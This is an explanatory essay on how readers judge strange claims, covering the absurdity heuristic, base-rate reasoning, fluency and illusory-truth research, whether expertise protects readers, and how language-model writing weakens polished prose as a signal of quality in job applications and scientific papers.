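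His 1953 forecast was too vague to be proved wrong by any particular date. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 they were nowhere near it. Many people in the 1960s would have found Simon's forecast and the translating machine with an encyclopedia equally far-fetched, so they could not have judged from that impression which one to expect within their lifetimes.

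### Where to stop arguing

Scott Alexander defends the absurdity heuristic, which is doubting a conclusion because it sounds absurd, in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (2022). He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi project that was to include a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether he was just relying on the heuristic.

Alexander answers that every argument relies somewhere on dismissing a possibility as absurd. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check their past projects, but then he would be assuming that they aren't hiding some amazing construction technology. At some point he has to reject a possibility as absurd without arguing against it. When writing for other people, he thinks he can stop at the first point his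 readers accept. If they already agree that Neom is absurd, he needn't calculate anything, but if some of them believe in it, he should give them more of an argument. He remembers looking for rebuttals to a book on extrasensory perception and finding only people who laughed at the idea.

He is right that the chain of assumptions has to stop somewhere, but some stopping places are better than others. People have a lot of experience with what buildings cost, but none with buildings as long as Ireland. An argument that ends in a judgement about building costs is therefore better supported than one that ends in a judgement about Neom as a whole, even if both judgements are intuitive.

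Alexander had criticized the heuristic more strongly in an earlier essay, after a conversation in a Cairo café. He had been sympathetic to the argument that Christianity must be false because it involves a talking snake. Then a young Muslim woman told him she was relieved that he objected to religion because of contradictions in scripture, and that he wasn't one of those people who believe monkeys turned into humans. He admitted that he more or less was. She said no book could change her mind, and he realized that he had dismissed the talking snake in the same way. He concluded that an idea many intelligent people believe deserves study before anyone rejects it, and that a plausible story about why they are biased may itself be wrong.

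The two cases differ because biologists don't claim that monkeys have human babies, while some Christians do believe in the snake. Before calling a belief absurd, it helps to find out whether anyone holds it in that form.

The Cairo lesson also fits awkwardly with Alexander's treatment of Neom. A government's plan to spend $500 billion on something is at least a hint that it might work. He explains this away by calling the Saudi king a megalomaniac and saying that people are afraid to disagree with him, which is the kind of story he had warned against. He admits this, and says he has no great answer to when someone thinking alone should stop. One of his partial answers is to track how often predictions come true. If things a person gives a 1 percent chance happen a third of the time, that person is dismissing things as absurd too quickly.

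Another reason to be cautious about a sense of absurdity is that people learn what is silly from experience, so this sense should be least reliable about things that have no precedent. An idea can also seem absurd because of what people associate with it. When researchers at Cambridge planned a project on threats to human survival, newspapers illustrated the story with red-eyed robots, which made it look like a film plot. But ignoring an unreliable feeling only removes a reason for doubt. Someone who ignores it still needs a positive reason to worry about AI more than about, say, people who summon demons.

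Absurdity is only one of the quick grounds for dismissing AI risk. David Krueger lists ordinary rules of thumb that count against it. Some are about strangeness, such as the idea being too extreme or coming from science fiction. Others are about the poor record of people who warn about new technology, or how hard the claim is to test. Krueger thinks busy researchers may be right to ignore a claim that fails so many good rules, but not after someone they respect has made a careful case for it.

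A senior AI safety researcher complained that some of the rules are straw men, such as the rule that only outsiders worry about AI, which Krueger himself says is false. Another commenter thought the rule about testing was partly right. Good work on a problem is harder without quick feedback, but someone who believed only tested claims could never prepare for anything new.

### Strange names

Unfamiliar words are hard to read, and a reader might mistake that difficulty for absurdity in the claim itself. Song and Schwarz (2009) tested a similar effect in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*. They asked 20 students to rate how harmful invented food additives were from their names alone. On a seven-point scale, hard-to-pronounce names such as Hnegripitrom averaged 4.12, and easier ones such as Magnalroxate averaged 3.70. In a second experiment, with 15 students, the gap was wider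 (4.76 against 3.68). The hard names also made the additives seem newer, which accounted for part of the difference in perceived harm.

Dislike of hard-to-pronounce names can't be the whole explanation. Song and Schwarz asked 35 more students about fairground rides, and the students thought the rides with hard-to-pronounce names were more likely to make them sick, but also more exciting.

These experiments used only five names of each kind for the additives and three for the rides. If one or two of the hard names happened to sound poisonous for some other reason, testing more people would not help, because every participant would see the same misleading names. Bahník and Vranka (2017) therefore made up many new names for *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, with details given in Bahník's thesis. In one experiment, 572 people rated some of the original names and some of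 50 new ones, this time as the names of medicines or poisons. The original names that were harder to pronounce again seemed more harmful, but there was no significant effect among the new names. An experiment with 186 Czech participants and 40 new additive names also found no significant effect on perceived harm. The new names that were harder to pronounce did still make additives seem newer.

A further experiment tested 206 names for rides on 950 people. Longer names made the rides seem riskier, and once Bahník controlled for length, ease of pronunciation made no difference. In the original experiment, all the hard-to-pronounce names had been longer than the easy ones.

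Pronunciation does seem to affect other judgements. *Mood and fluency* (Löffler, Naber and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments in which 1,183 people liked pronounceable strings of letters better and trusted online sellers more if the sellers' names were easy to say. In *Make It Short and Easy*, people were slightly less worried about buying from sellers with easy names (2.68 against 2.83 on the rating scale). *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims* reports a small effect on how risky tour guides seemed, but in an experiment with only 28 people.

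So there is better evidence that hard names make things seem new than that they make them seem dangerous, and none of these experiments tested whether hard wording makes a claim seem absurd. Even if it does, hard wording doesn't make a claim improbable. "Isochoric heating augments the pressure of a confined gas" is hard to read, but it only means that heating a gas in a sealed, rigid container raises the pressure, which is ordinary. A claim can also be easy to read and almost certainly false, such as "The moon will fall into the sea on Tuesday." To check whether a claim seems strange because of its wording, a reader can put it into plain words. If it still seems strange, the reader has to ask how often claims like it are true.

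### How strong must the argument be?

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 strange claims are true, and that someone has written an essay in favour of each of the 1,000. Suppose also that a reader is convinced by 90 percent of the essays for true claims and 10 percent of the essays for false ones. The reader will then be convinced by 18 essays for true claims and 98 for false ones. So even after reading a convincing essay, the reader should think its claim has only an 18 in 116 chance of being true, or about 16 percent.

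The odds against a strange claim start at 49 to 1. The claim becomes more likely than not only if the evidence is more than 49 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true | Belief in the claim, starting from 2% |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3% |
| 9 | 16% |
| 49 | 50% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 441 | 90% |

Few essays are strong enough on their own to raise a reader's belief in a claim from 2 percent to more than 50 percent, and even an argument in which the reader can find no mistake may not be. If one false claim in fifty comes with an argument that good, finding no mistake multiplies the odds by at most 50, which raises the belief to just over 50 percent. Several independent pieces of evidence can do this more easily. Six of them, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, multiply the odds by 64 and raise the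 belief to 57 percent. If all six come from the same source, though, they may be worth little more than one.

A reader can also be too sceptical by counting a claim's strangeness twice. The starting estimate of 2 percent already takes that strangeness into account, and the reader counts it again if they mark down a strong argument because its conclusion is strange.

The 2 percent is invented, and in real cases people often disagree about the starting figure. To bring a claim that starts at 5 percent to even odds, the evidence would need to be only 19 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For a claim that starts at 0.1 percent, it would need to be 999 times as likely. Readers who see a warning about AI as one more prediction of the end of the world will start very low, because all of those predictions have failed so far, although nobody would be left to record one that came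 true. Readers who see it as a forecast about computers will start higher, since most of the computer forecasts in Albright's study came true. Both comparisons are fair, so it makes sense to try more than one starting figure and see whether the conclusion changes.

Some claims are worth acting on even if they are probably false. People insure their houses against fire, though the chance of one in any given year is much less than 2 percent. If a reader finishes a convincing essay about a possible catastrophe and gives its conclusion a 16 percent chance of being true, the reader has good reason to look into it further without yet believing it.

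## Does training in a field protect readers?

A reader who decides to look further into a strange claim can study the subject or ask someone who has. Both help more if training makes people harder to impress with irrelevant detail or repetition. In the 2008 experiment, irrelevant brain facts impressed students on a neuroscience course but not neuroscience experts, so a little training may not be enough.

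### Brain facts at six levels of expertise

Since 2008 the primatologist Julia Fischer has used the four explanations of the "curse of knowledge" in a lecture for biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen. Each student gets one explanation on a slip of paper and rates it from −2 to 2. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Fischer, Pearl Väth and their colleagues report the average ratings from 887 students:

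| | Without brain facts | With brain facts |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The brain facts barely improved the circular explanation and made the good one seem worse, as they had for the experts in 2008. But the results varied a lot from year to year, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part. The students also all judged explanations of the same finding, and the result may depend more on that finding than on their training. People with qualifications ranging from a general degree to a neuroscience doctorate rated the same explanations online, and their average ratings fell in much the same order.

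The online study, which Väth and colleagues preregistered, used all 18 findings from 2008. Each participant was meant to rate four explanations from −3 to 3, one of each kind. The statistical model behind the results allows a rough calculation of how much brain facts changed the odds of a higher rating at each level of expertise:

| Level of expertise | People | Brain facts multiplied the odds by |
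|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| General university degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| Doctorate in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

Good explanations also had 2.0 times the odds of circular ones. So for people who had only finished high school, adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain helped an explanation about as much as making it good instead of circular, while for the neuroscientists the added sentence counted against the explanation.

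Expertise made no significant difference to how well people told good explanations from circular ones, though. Across all levels of expertise, good explanations were rated 0.89 on average and circular ones 0.20. Even some people with years of academic experience rated circular explanations 2 or 3. Väth and colleagues suggest a "curse of expertise", in which experts overestimate how well they understand their own field.

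A simpler possibility is that the study was too small to detect an advantage. Väth and colleagues had planned for 1,000 participants but ran out of time at 584, of whom 430 rated anything. Only 84 of those 430 were in the top two levels. The scale also mixes two kinds of training. Its first four levels measure general education and its last two measure expertise in neuroscience, so a history professor would count as someone with a general degree. Väth and colleagues also modeled the effect as changing steadily from one level to the next, so their results can't show whether a chemistry degree protects people or only training in neuroscience does.

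### Science courses and philosophy

According to Väth and colleagues, the full version of Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor's study of six sciences found that people with more scientific literacy, or who had taken science courses, were better at telling good explanations from bad ones. People who are already good at this may be more likely to take science courses, so the courses may not be the cause.

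In an earlier report on that study, Hopkins and colleagues compared psychology students with online workers. Both groups rated good explanations about 1.8 on average, but the students rated bad ones only 0.24, compared with 0.76 for the workers. Adding material from a more basic science raised the workers' ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99 and barely changed their ratings of good ones. The students showed no significant difference of this kind. But when Weisberg and colleagues had people choose between a good explanation and a circular one with brain facts, it was mostly the undergraduates who did worse, so being a student does not reliably protect readers.

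For *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or in philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that these experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. The students and online workers in the earlier study averaged 1.76 and 0.53, so the experts rated bad explanations much lower and good ones no higher. Training may help people notice what a bad explanation lacks more than it helps them appreciate the merits of a good one.

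It is less clear how far such an advantage extends beyond a person's own subject. Kilov argues in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* that experts often can't transfer their skill even to fields that seem similar. If so, a chemist reading about psychology might do little better than any other educated reader. The three failed replications in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* also suggest that irrelevant chemistry or physics has little effect on anyone, which would make protection against it hard to measure.

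Philosophers practise finding gaps in arguments on any subject, but this may not make their intuitions about particular cases steadier. *Philosophical expertise and scientific expertise* acknowledges experiments suggesting that these intuitions may be as open to irrelevant influences as anyone else's. The paper still defends a presumption that philosophers have expertise, though not in intuition. Finding a circular argument is a different skill from having steady intuitions, so philosophers could be good at the first and ordinary at the second.

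Some courses try to teach people to check arguments. *Redesigning a General Education Science Course to Promote Critical Thinking* describes one that covers argumentation, logical fallacies and the difference between science and pseudoscience, with case studies such as the controversy over vaccines and autism. Researchers could test whether a course like this protects readers by giving students padded explanations months later, without warning, and comparing them with students who took a different course. Fischer's lecture can't test this, because the students rate the explanations before they learn what is wrong with them.

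### Does it help to know the right answer?

Experts' greater knowledge of their subject may not protect them from false statements about it. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues reported that repetition made statements seem truer whether or not people knew enough to judge them.

They then compared two models of how people decide. Each model has three probabilities: *K*, that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge; *F*, that the ease of reading leads them to answer "true"; and *G*, that they guess "true" if they have nothing else to go on. In the *knowledge-conditional* model, people rely on ease only if they can't retrieve the answer. In the *fluency-conditional* model, they search for the answer only if ease has not already decided the matter. For a false statement, the chance of answering "true" is therefore

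knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G.

Suppose that *G* is 50 percent and repetition raises *F* from 10 to 30 percent. These are the chances that someone will call a false statement true:

| | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known falsehood (K = 90%), knowledge first | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Well-known falsehood (K = 90%), ease first | 14.5% | 33.5% |
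| Obscure falsehood (K = 20%), knowledge first | 44% | 52% |
| Obscure falsehood (K = 20%), ease first | 46% | 58% |

The two models differ most for well-known falsehoods. They don't differ for true statements, because in both a person rejects a true statement only if knowledge, ease and guessing all fail to produce a "true". Schmidt and Heck (2024) explain that repetition in the ease-first model makes people worse at telling true from false, while in the other model it only shifts the answers of people who lack the knowledge.

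The ease-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better. In *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), Anat Shechter and Karl Christoph Klauer argue that the comparison was flawed. In the knowledge-first model, *F* and *G* appear only together, inside the square brackets. An *F* of 20 percent with a *G* of 50 percent gives the same result as the reverse, so the data can't determine either. In that model, people also retrieve knowledge equally easily for true and false statements. But someone who reads that nocturnal desert animals sleep at night has to remember that they sleep by day and then notice the conflict, whereas the true version matches the memory directly.

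After fixing both problems, Shechter and Klauer reanalysed seven sets of data, including Fazio and colleagues' own, and found that neither model clearly outperformed the other. They also pointed out that Fazio and colleagues counted a statement as a well-known falsehood if 60 percent of a test group got it right, which means many participants may not have known the answer.

Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and obviously implausible ones. Repetition made all three seem truer, but the effect was smallest for the implausible ones (*d* = 0.17, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements). The knowledge-first model fitted these results, but the ease-first model did not.

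In the second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg saw a hint before each statement. One helpful hint, that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't, came before the claim that a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine. Helpful hints made the students much better at telling true from false but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, though not well. Repetition also affected true statements more than false ones, which neither model predicts.

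So the 2015 title is too strong, but Shechter and Klauer haven't shown that knowledge removes the effect. Knowledge seems to weaken it when people are certain. Knowledge also influences their answers far more than repetition does, so someone who knows the right answer will usually still give it. Older adults may have an advantage here, since Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (*Competing cues*, 2017) found that they relied on what they knew even when false statements were easy to process.

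### Intelligence and careful thinking

Training that makes people better thinkers in general may not protect them from the truth effect, in which repeating a claim makes people more likely to believe it. De keersmaecker et al. (2019) looked for a connection between thinking ability and this effect in seven studies with 2,196 people. Some took intelligence tests or described how much they relied on intuition. Others solved problems whose obvious answer is wrong. Repetition raised belief in every study, but when the studies were combined, none of these measures predicted by how much. For intelligence, the data were about 21 times as likely if there was no connection as under the alternative hypothesis tested.

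However, the individual scores were rough. In the three studies of intelligence, each person's score was the difference between ten yes-or-no answers about repeated statements and ten about new ones. Chance would account for about half of the variation in such scores, enough to shrink a true correlation of 0.3 to about 0.2. The studies could therefore have missed a weak connection, though a strong one is unlikely.

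Intelligence could also either protect readers or make them easier to mislead. An intelligent person may question a statement more, but may also remember it better, which would make it easier to process the next time.

More time to think doesn't seem to help. In *Judging fast and slow*, Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) found that time pressure did not increase the truth effect in any of three experiments, though they had expected people to rely more on how easy a statement was to process when they had to hurry.

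### Facts, vocabulary and checking

Training in a field can give readers facts, familiarity with the vocabulary, and a habit of checking claims. The evidence that knowing facts protects readers is fairly good but limited. The neuroscientists in Fischer's study could tell that the brain sentence added nothing, and Shechter and Klauer's participants were harder to sway about obvious falsehoods. In both cases, people knew something directly relevant to the sentence they were judging.

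There is little evidence that knowing a field's vocabulary protects readers. The neuroscience students in the 2008 study must have known more of the terms than the novices did, yet the brain facts impressed them even more. Eriksson's readers with scientific degrees were not impressed by his meaningless equation, but more than knowledge of the symbols may have helped them. Vocabulary should help in one situation, when a technical term only restates the thing to be explained. A reader who knows the word "mnemonic" can see that a "mnemonic retention profile" explains nothing about forgetting, but only if they stop to ask what the term adds.

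Checking whether a statement is true is the protection with the best experimental evidence. The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues found that people who make this judgment when they first read a statement show little truth effect later. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) found the same protection whether people saw few or many advertisements.

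It is less certain that checking works without knowledge. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) describe a study by Brashier and colleagues in which acting as a fact-checker while reading eliminated the truth effect only for falsehoods people knew enough to reject. However, the average truth effect after checking is close to zero even though most experiments use obscure trivia. Perhaps asking whether a statement is true makes people remember their doubts even when they can't settle the question.

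These people were all following an instruction an experimenter had just given them, and the benefit seems to fade within days. The experiments show that checking helps, but they don't show that years of training in a field make it a habit.

### Who is an expert on AI risk?

The experiments used trivia and textbook science, so applying their results to arguments about AI risk is an inference. An essay might claim that training can give an AI system the wrong goal, that very capable systems will exist within ten years, that competition will push companies to release them too early, and that even a small chance of extinction outweighs large benefits. To judge all four claims, a reader would need to know about machine learning, forecasting, economics and philosophy. Most experts are trained in at most one of these fields, so they read the rest of the essay as laypeople.

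Training in machine learning should help most with the first claim, because researchers can test how existing systems learn. It gives less protection against a confidently predicted date. Bach (2019) notes in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status* that experts outperform novices in fields like meteorology and chess, but generally not in long-term political forecasting or financial advice. Meteorologists find out the next day whether they were right about rain, but nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting when AI will reach some level of ability or whether it will then cause a catastrophe. A researcher who has heard the same date at every conference has no known answer to compare it with, and if the results on intelligence carry over, being clever won't make the date seem less familiar.

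Economists and philosophers have the opposite problem. An economist may see that the claim about competition depends on whether customers will pay for safer products, but accept a mistaken account of how AI systems learn. A philosopher who knows no machine learning may notice that the essay moves from "could" to "will" without giving a reason, but be unable to say whether one exists.

The most useful training would therefore combine real knowledge of at least one of these fields with practice in asking what would show each step to be wrong. Readers with that training might still carry their confidence from the part they know into the parts they don't. Similarly, if a professor of machine learning calls the whole essay convincing, that is good evidence for the claim about training but much weaker evidence for the other three.

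## Is polished prose still a sign of quality when language models can write it?

A reader who can judge only one of an essay's four claims may use the quality of the writing to help decide whether to trust the other three, since an author who took care over the sentences may also have taken care over the facts. But this inference depends on polished prose taking effort, and with language models it takes very little.

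### When polish separates careful writers from careless ones

A *costly signal* is a mark of quality that is informative because it is harder for low-quality senders to produce. The idea comes from a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence, and most later work has applied it to education. It fits writing just as well. Suppose readers can't see whether an author is careful, but they trust polished essays more, and this trust is worth *b* to the author. Polish costs careless authors more, perhaps because they first have to work out what they mean. Authors polish their essays if the benefit exceeds the cost, so only the careful ones do it when

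cost to careful authors < *b* < cost to careless authors.

Say that the benefit is worth 10 hours of work, and that half of all authors are careful:

| Cost to careful authors | Cost to careless authors | Who polishes | Chance that a polished essay has a careful author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 15 hours | Careful authors | 100% |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | Everyone | 50% |
| 0.1 hours | 0.2 hours | Everyone | 50% |

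In the first row, a careless author would spend 15 hours on polish for a benefit worth 10, so readers can rely on polish as a sign of quality. In the last row, a language model does the polishing. It still takes careless authors twice as long as careful ones, but both spend far less than 10 hours, so everyone polishes and readers learn nothing from it. The middle row shows that readers can learn nothing from polish even when it takes a lot of time.

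Real authors and readers don't behave this neatly. If readers notice that everyone polishes, they will stop rewarding it, and *b* will fall. But polish would separate the two groups again only if *b* fell to between 0.1 and 0.2 hours.

### Job applications

The most direct evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. In April 2023 it gave workers on its more expensive plans a tool that writes a cover letter with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

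In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for small coding jobs from 2021 to 2024. They had a language model grade about 1.6 million applications on nine criteria. Five were about how well the application was tailored to the job, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job post. The other four were about general quality, such as correct English and a professional tone.

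Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in a letter's score as much as a $25.67 price cut, on bids between $30 and $250. They valued the tailoring, since general quality had no statistically significant value to them. Spence's model can explain why. Workers can polish one letter and send it to every employer, so polish takes little effort per application, but they have to tailor each letter separately. Polish in the ordinary sense may therefore have been a poor signal in this market even before language models.

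Tailoring was a good signal because it took time, even though applicants spent an average of only about a minute and a half on each job post and reply. Those who spent longer wrote more tailored applications and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

By spring 2024 the value of a standard deviation had fallen to $14.85. Applications written with the website's tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for applications from before ChatGPT. Among those written with the tool, the ones that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell applications apart, but a high score no longer predicted a five-star rating for the work, although the time an applicant had spent still did.

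Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications on the same website over eight months around the tool's launch. They measured how tailored a cover letter was by how closely its distinctive words matched those in the job post. Access to the tool increased tailoring most among applicants whose earlier letters were the least tailored. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52 percent, and the link with job offers disappeared.

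The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for other letters. People who still wrote their own letters therefore probably lost some of the benefit of tailoring, as one would expect if employers couldn't reliably tell the two kinds apart, though some of the other letters may have been written with ChatGPT. Employers who had hired on the website before reduced the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, and other employers reduced it by just over a quarter.

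These two studies cover the same website and the same event, so they are not fully independent evidence. The 52 percent figure also comes from a before-and-after comparison. Cui and colleagues could compare workers with and without the tool, but they had no comparison group of employers, because every employer was receiving the new letters. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, which may explain part of the change. Tailoring was also only a modest signal before the launch, when a letter one standard deviation more tailored raised an applicant's chance of getting the job from about 0.6 to 0.7 percent.

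Effort may still matter. When a worker spent longer editing one machine-written draft than another, that application was more likely to win an offer. This may be because employers noticed improvements that neither measure of tailoring captures, or because workers spend longest on the jobs that suit them best.

### Scientific papers

Researchers have also studied how language models affect scientific writing, but they measured how complex the prose was, and so how hard it was to read, not how tailored. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review. They used the words in each abstract to estimate whether a language model had helped to write it. They measured complexity by reversing a standard readability score, Flesch Reading Ease:

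206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Longer words lower the score a lot. A text with 20 words per sentence scores about 51 if its words average 1.6 syllables, and about 17 if they average 2.

Among preprints written without a language model, the more complex ones were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among those written with one, the more complex ones were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

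Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak research. But reviewers gave these papers lower scores, so any disguise was not very effective. Complexity may instead reflect how much of the text the model wrote. Someone who asks a model to correct a few sentences will usually end up with simpler prose than someone who asks it to write the whole paper, and people who have a model write the whole paper may also be less careful researchers.

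Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, an editorial in the management journal Organization Science, report results that fit this explanation. They used detection software to estimate how much of each abstract a language model had written. These are the outcomes for papers submitted after ChatGPT came out:

| Estimated AI writing | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
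|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 12% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 13% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 70% | 3% |

Only heavy use of AI was associated with a penalty. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI writing made no significant difference to the editors' decisions. Heavy use may therefore be more common among authors whose papers were weaker anyway, though this comparison has less data and could miss a real effect.

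The journal now receives 42 percent more papers than before ChatGPT. Between January 2021 and January 2026, the average readability of abstracts fell by 1.28 standard deviations. Abstracts with more AI writing had longer words and more jargon, but fewer passive verbs and fewer hedges such as "might".

If text that is easier to process seems truer, these harder abstracts should if anything be less persuasive. It also isn't clear that complexity was a consistent sign of quality before language models. More complex preprints did better in Kusumegi and colleagues' data, but at Organization Science the easier abstracts did slightly better, even after accounting for AI writing. None of these studies covered essays for general readers. An essayist can get plain, friendly prose from a model as easily as complex prose.

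### Confidence in machine-written explanations

Many readers also get explanations directly from language models. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell when these explanations are wrong. In one of their experiments, 179 people saw models' answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Each answer came with a long explanation (typically about 60 to 120 words), a short one, or only a phrase such as "I am sure".

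Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, people who read long explanations would be more confident in the right one about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With no explanation the figure was 57 percent, which was not reliably different from 54. In a related experiment, the figure was about 59 or 60 percent for people who read the models' ordinary explanations, and 75 to 78 percent for the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

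The researchers chose the length of each explanation, so length couldn't be a clue to whether the answer was right. It might be a clue with human writers, since people who can explain something at length often know more about it. A long explanation also gives readers more chances to spot a mistake, but that didn't help here because most participants knew too little about the exam subjects to find one.

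People also overestimated how often the models were right, but this result is weaker. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. People who expected a higher score may have had a reasonable idea of how the models do on ordinary questions. The models are also old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but readers may be no better at noticing the mistakes that remain.

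Participants were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's own probability of being correct, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedges can therefore help readers, as long as the writer uses them where he or she is unsure.

Machine-written explanations can also make people feel that they understand more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) gave 128 people seven charts meant to show how an AI system reached its predictions. One chart highlighted the part of a circuit board that had led a system to reject the board. Everyone saw each chart with and without an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. With the explanations, the average rating for "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and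 trust in the system's predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

Truss and colleagues did not test what people had understood, so some of the gain could be an illusion of explanatory depth. It could also be real, because the charts are hard to read and the explanations show how to read them. The rise in trust may also be reasonable, because people read in the text about the circuit board that such charts had helped inspectors find 93 percent of defects instead of 82 percent. A test with new circuit boards, including some the system had judged wrongly, would show whether the explanations help people know when to trust it.

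### More papers, less understanding?

Scientists may be open to similar illusions. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) describe four jobs that scientists hope to give AI: summarising the literature, standing in for human participants or other sources of data, analysing data too large or complex for people, and judging papers. They warn that scientists who trust AI with these jobs may fall for three illusions:

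- **Explanatory depth.** Scientists think they understand a result because the AI system predicts it well.
- **Exploratory breadth.** They think they are considering every possible hypothesis, when they are only considering those that AI tools can test.
- **Objectivity.** They think the tools have no point of view, when the tools have absorbed one from their training data and developers.

Messeri and Crockett fear a science in which "we produce more but understand less". They argue that better AI would not solve the problem, because scientists can overestimate how much they understand even when the AI is right. More convincing tools might make it worse.

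One could object that scientists have always relied on things they don't fully understand, such as colleagues' statistics or the software in a microscope. Messeri and Crockett accept that people know more by dividing up the work. Their stronger argument is that if most laboratories rely on a few similar tools, they may all miss the same things, with nobody left to notice.

This argument is about what could happen, and the evidence since then is mixed. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted language models cited newer and slightly less famous work, and in two of the three archives they also cited more books. That is evidence against a narrowing of what scientists read, though we can learn little from it about which methods they use. But at Organization Science, peer reviews with a lot of AI writing covered a narrower range of topics than other reviews, with more about theory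 and less about data.

### An unfair signal

Polish was never purely a sign of care, because it also depended on how well someone wrote English. Suppose the benefit of polish is again worth 10 hours, there are equal numbers of four kinds of author, and readers know all this but can't tell who is who:

| Author | Cost of polish before language models | Reader's belief that the author is careful, before | After everyone polishes |
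|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, fluent in English | 4 hours | 100% | 50% |
| Careful, not fluent | 14 hours | 33% | 50% |
| Careless, fluent | 15 hours | 33% | 50% |
| Careless, not fluent | 30 hours | 33% | 50% |

At first, only careful authors who write fluently polish their work. Readers can't distinguish careful authors who lack fluency from careless ones, so they underrate the careful ones. When polish takes little effort, readers become worse at identifying careful authors overall. They judge careful authors who lack fluency more fairly, but careless authors also benefit.

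Language models do seem to help such authors write more. After researchers began using them, their preprint output rose relative to that of similar researchers who didn't. Depending on the archive, the rise was 43 to 89 percent for people with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24 to 46 percent for people with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to fluency. The figures also probably include more than the effect of the models, because people may turn to a language model when they already have more papers to write.

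More papers don't guarantee fairer decisions. At Organization Science, teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language were about 32 percentage points more likely to have a paper rejected without review, and AI writing did not narrow this gap. Editors may have been responding to the papers' topics or methods rather than their English, in which case better prose would not have helped. A language model may still remove an unfair obstacle elsewhere, such as grammar that makes a reader give up on a good argument.

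### What readers use instead

Reputation can replace polished prose as a sign of quality. After Freelancer.com introduced its writing tool, the link between workers' reputation scores and callbacks grew by 22 percent. A past record is harder to fake than a cover letter, but newcomers don't have one. Before ChatGPT, 71 percent of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's sample had never won a job on the website, though they sent only 13 percent of the applications. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that journal editors will likewise rely more on famous names and universities, which would cancel out some of the benefit of language models to researchers who aren't fluent in English.

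Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written applications and have to judge workers by price, reputation and other visible facts. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19 percent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when employers could compare little except price. Employers ended up about as well off as before, because lower wages made up for hiring weaker workers.

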